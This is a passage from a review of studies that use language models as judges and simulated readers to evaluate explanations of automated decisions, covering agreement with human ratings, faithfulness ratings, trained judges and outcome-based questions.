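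The overall correlation of 0.69 also combines differences between texts with differences between qualities. If people and GPT-5.4 both tend to give higher marks for clarity than for transparency, the correlation rises even if they disagree about which text is clearest. For single qualities, the correlations ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.89 for usefulness in taking the next step, where GPT-5.4 ranked the texts in nearly the opposite order from people. Each of these correlations is based on only four texts, so even the extreme values are weak evidence.

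An agency choosing between language models needs only the right order, which is easier to get than the right scores. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compare the judge to a thermometer that reads too high but still shows which of two rooms is warmer. The order is safe if

|judge's error for A − judge's error for B| < |people's average for A − people's average for B|

If a model judge overrated Llama's tax explanations by 1 point, Granite's by 1.3 and Flan's by 1.5, it would still rank Flan last, because people rated Flan at least 0.77 points below the others on fidelity. But it would rank Granite above Llama, because people rated Llama only 0.24 points higher on average. A model judge is therefore most reliable when the differences between candidates are obvious. A judge that favours its own writing is especially risky, because it inflates only one candidate's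 score.

Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models in adaptations of five human studies. In one of these studies, healthcare workers had used three kinds of explanation to improve a prediction model, with fairly small differences in success between the three. Twelve of the 14 models tended towards the same order as the healthcare workers, but the agreement was clearly better than chance for only five. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test with seven models, reproduced most of the conclusions of a human study, and the agreement again varied by model.

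Simulated respondents can also make results look too certain. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models imitating individual people matched the people's average scores quite well, but the models' answers varied less from person to person. A significance test on 128 simulated taxpayers would underestimate how much real taxpayers disagree.

### Rating faithfulness without the decision logic

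GPT-5.4 also rated how faithful each explanation was, but it had no access to the prediction model. Its input was the prediction, some facts about the case, the explanation and the name of the explanation method.

The explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings. SHAP scored highest and LIME, another way of scoring features, scored lowest. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the ratings with a test that removes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. The correlation was only −0.13. The ratings did agree with measures of how stable an explanation is under small changes to the case, but the researchers note that this could reflect SHAP doing better than LIME on both. Without access to the decision logic, a model can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, so GPT-5.4 may have been rating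 the methods' reputations.

Ratings also depend on which model is the judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4 rated the same explanations as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4's ratings of overall interpretability had a correlation of 0.67 with Claude's and 0.18 with Mistral's. Claude's and Mistral's ratings were uncorrelated (−0.02). The researchers describe the models' patterns as broadly similar, which seems generous for overall interpretability.

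### Training a judge on people's ratings

Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, trained the judge on human ratings instead of relying on a prompt. They had 206 people rate 30 explanations on eight qualities. Each explanation described changes that would have led to a different outcome. The models then predicted whether the average rating for each quality was low, medium or high, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

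Without training, GPT-4 was right 63% of the time. Training raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 57% to 85% in a test where the model had already seen people's ratings of the same explanations on other qualities. It reached 81% on six explanations it had not seen.

The researchers also trained models to imitate four individual participants and reached accuracies of 66% to 90%. These figures are far higher than the tax result, but the task was easier. Each model had learned from most of the person's other answers and chose among only three categories. The explanations also ranged from sensible to absurd, and some advised people to change facts such as their age. Average satisfaction ran from 1.4 to 5.2 on a six-point scale, which means the texts accounted for much more of the variation. An agency comparing two competent drafts of a tax letter would face a harder problem.

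The trained model predicted understandability perfectly, but the researchers had deliberately written every explanation to be understandable. The test therefore can't show whether the model would detect an explanation that confuses people.

Training on ratings may also teach the judge people's biases. Ratings for most of the qualities rose and fell together, and Domnich and colleagues suspect that participants graded each explanation as a whole. A model that learns to predict such ratings will reproduce this halo effect.

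### Asking about the outcome

Arunkumar V used language models as judges for a different purpose, to find explanations that give no recourse. Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations of refusals with several reasons. They received the case, the rules and the decision, and gave three ratings from 1 to 5:

- Truth: are the stated reasons true of this case under the rules?
- Outcome: if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons, and nothing else, would the request be allowed?
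- Quality: how good is the explanation overall for the person who was refused?

The last three columns of this table show how well each rating separated explanations that give recourse from those that don't. The measure is AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for truth | Truth | Outcome | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
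| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

High marks for truth weren't necessarily mistakes, since most of the explanations did give a true reason. The tax letter that mentions only March would deserve a 5 for truth. But if the judge is asked whether the authority would accept the return once the taxpayer added only the March statement, it has to look for other obstacles and should find the problem with June. A question about consequences might also have helped the evaluators in *RGDT-Bench*, which barely beat guessing at spotting incomplete grounds.

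A general question about quality seems to work almost as well, but partly because of the question asked before it. When GPT-6 Luna answered only the quality question, its AUROC on the same explanations fell from 0.94 to 0.89. The outcome question worked as well alone as it did when both questions were asked.

Better wording doesn't make a weak judge reliable. Qwen's answers to the outcome question were only moderately informative, and less useful than its overall quality ratings. Arunkumar V could tell the good judge from the bad one only because a program had computed the right answers. An agency with such a program can check its letters directly, so it has little need for a judge. Agencies that haven't coded their rules have more need for a judge, but they can't easily tell whether it works. They could code a small part of the rules and test candidate judges on that part.

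The same change of wording would be easy to try in a survey of people. Researchers could ask raters who have the case file whether the tax return would be accepted if the taxpayer did what the letter implies, rather than how truthful the letter is.

### Models as readers

A model can also take the role of the person affected by a decision. Arunkumar V gave six small models 120 refusals written in plain language. Each refusal had at least two reasons, which had no fact in common. The explanation that came with it gave one reason, gave every reason, or said only that the agency had refused the request. The model then chose which facts to change to reverse the decision.

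When the explanation named one reason, 73% of answers changed only the facts in that reason. The chosen facts covered every reason in 1% to 4% of trials, depending on the model. The design nearly guarantees this failure, so the results for complete explanations are more informative. Success with those ranged from 11% to 96%, which means some simulated readers made little use of a text that contained everything they needed. Arunkumar V wrote the materials for a study with people and warns that the simulation isn't evidence about how people would act.

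Simulated readers may also barely use the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had models predict the output of programs that classify texts, such as by sorting biographies by occupation. The explanations improved the predictions only slightly. On several datasets, the models scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the category names, apparently because they classified the texts themselves.

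Hiding the category names created a different problem. The best "explanation" then just revealed which name belonged to which label, although this gave no information about how the program worked.

A model reading a tax letter has the same advantage. It can draw on the knowledge that tax authorities return incomplete forms, and it can easily work out that "periods 03 and 06" means March and June. Telling it to answer as someone with no technical background doesn't remove that knowledge. GPT-5.4 did rate explanations much lower for simplicity as an end user than as a developer, by 1.84 points on average. But Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues averaged the roles together before comparing them with people, so nobody knows whether real end users would agree.

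### Good explanations that didn't help

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether highly rated explanations help a reader do anything. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explained forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, using a method whose explanations had averaged more than 4 out of 5 for quality in an earlier study. The same two models then acted as readers in five experiments and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

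| Task | Accuracy without → with explanation | Confidence without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% → 39.2% | 3.81 → 3.92 |
| Same task, in the experiment with irrelevant explanations | 45.0% → 47.9% | 3.81 → 3.95 |
| Predict how the forecast changes when its inputs change | 53.3% → 57.9% | 3.97 → 4.00 |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% → 40.5% | 3.57 → 3.57 |
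| Judge whether a forecast is reliable: normal data | 95.0% → 98.3% | 3.98 → 3.99 |
| Judge whether a forecast is reliable: falsified data | 30.0% → 15.0% | 3.82 → 3.89 |

In the fourth task, the explanations appeared only in the examples. None of the accuracy gains was statistically significant, but the experiments were too small to rule out useful ones.

The paper also says that the explanations inflated confidence, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The only clear rise was 0.14 points, in the second experiment. Explanations of a different week's forecast raised confidence almost as much (to 3.90), though that rise narrowly missed significance. In the first experiment, confidence had already risen from 3.33 to 3.81 when readers received SHAP values and the forecasting model's accuracy figures, before they saw any explanation.

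The last row is the most worrying. The researchers falsified the household's past consumption, which made the forecasts unreliable, and the explanations accurately described how the model had used the false data. Readers who saw the explanations called 85% of these forecasts reliable, compared with 70% without explanations. A letter that is faithful to the decision logic can likewise make a decision based on wrong facts look sound.

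Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the effects could be larger in people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent text. This is plausible, given how well empty explanations satisfied people in the pensions experiment. But a model that reports 4 out of 5 for confidence may not be doing anything like what a person does when giving the same rating, so these experiments are more useful for deciding what to test on people than for predicting the results.

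The direct tests of an explanation's value also leave out the comparison that matters most to a lay reader. The readers in these tests had the SHAP values whether or not they saw the explanation, and a language model can read those numbers. The researchers didn't test the explanation alone because its prose would have repeated figures that the other readers didn't have. But conveying that information is the reason to write a letter to a refused applicant who can't interpret a SHAP value of +0.135.
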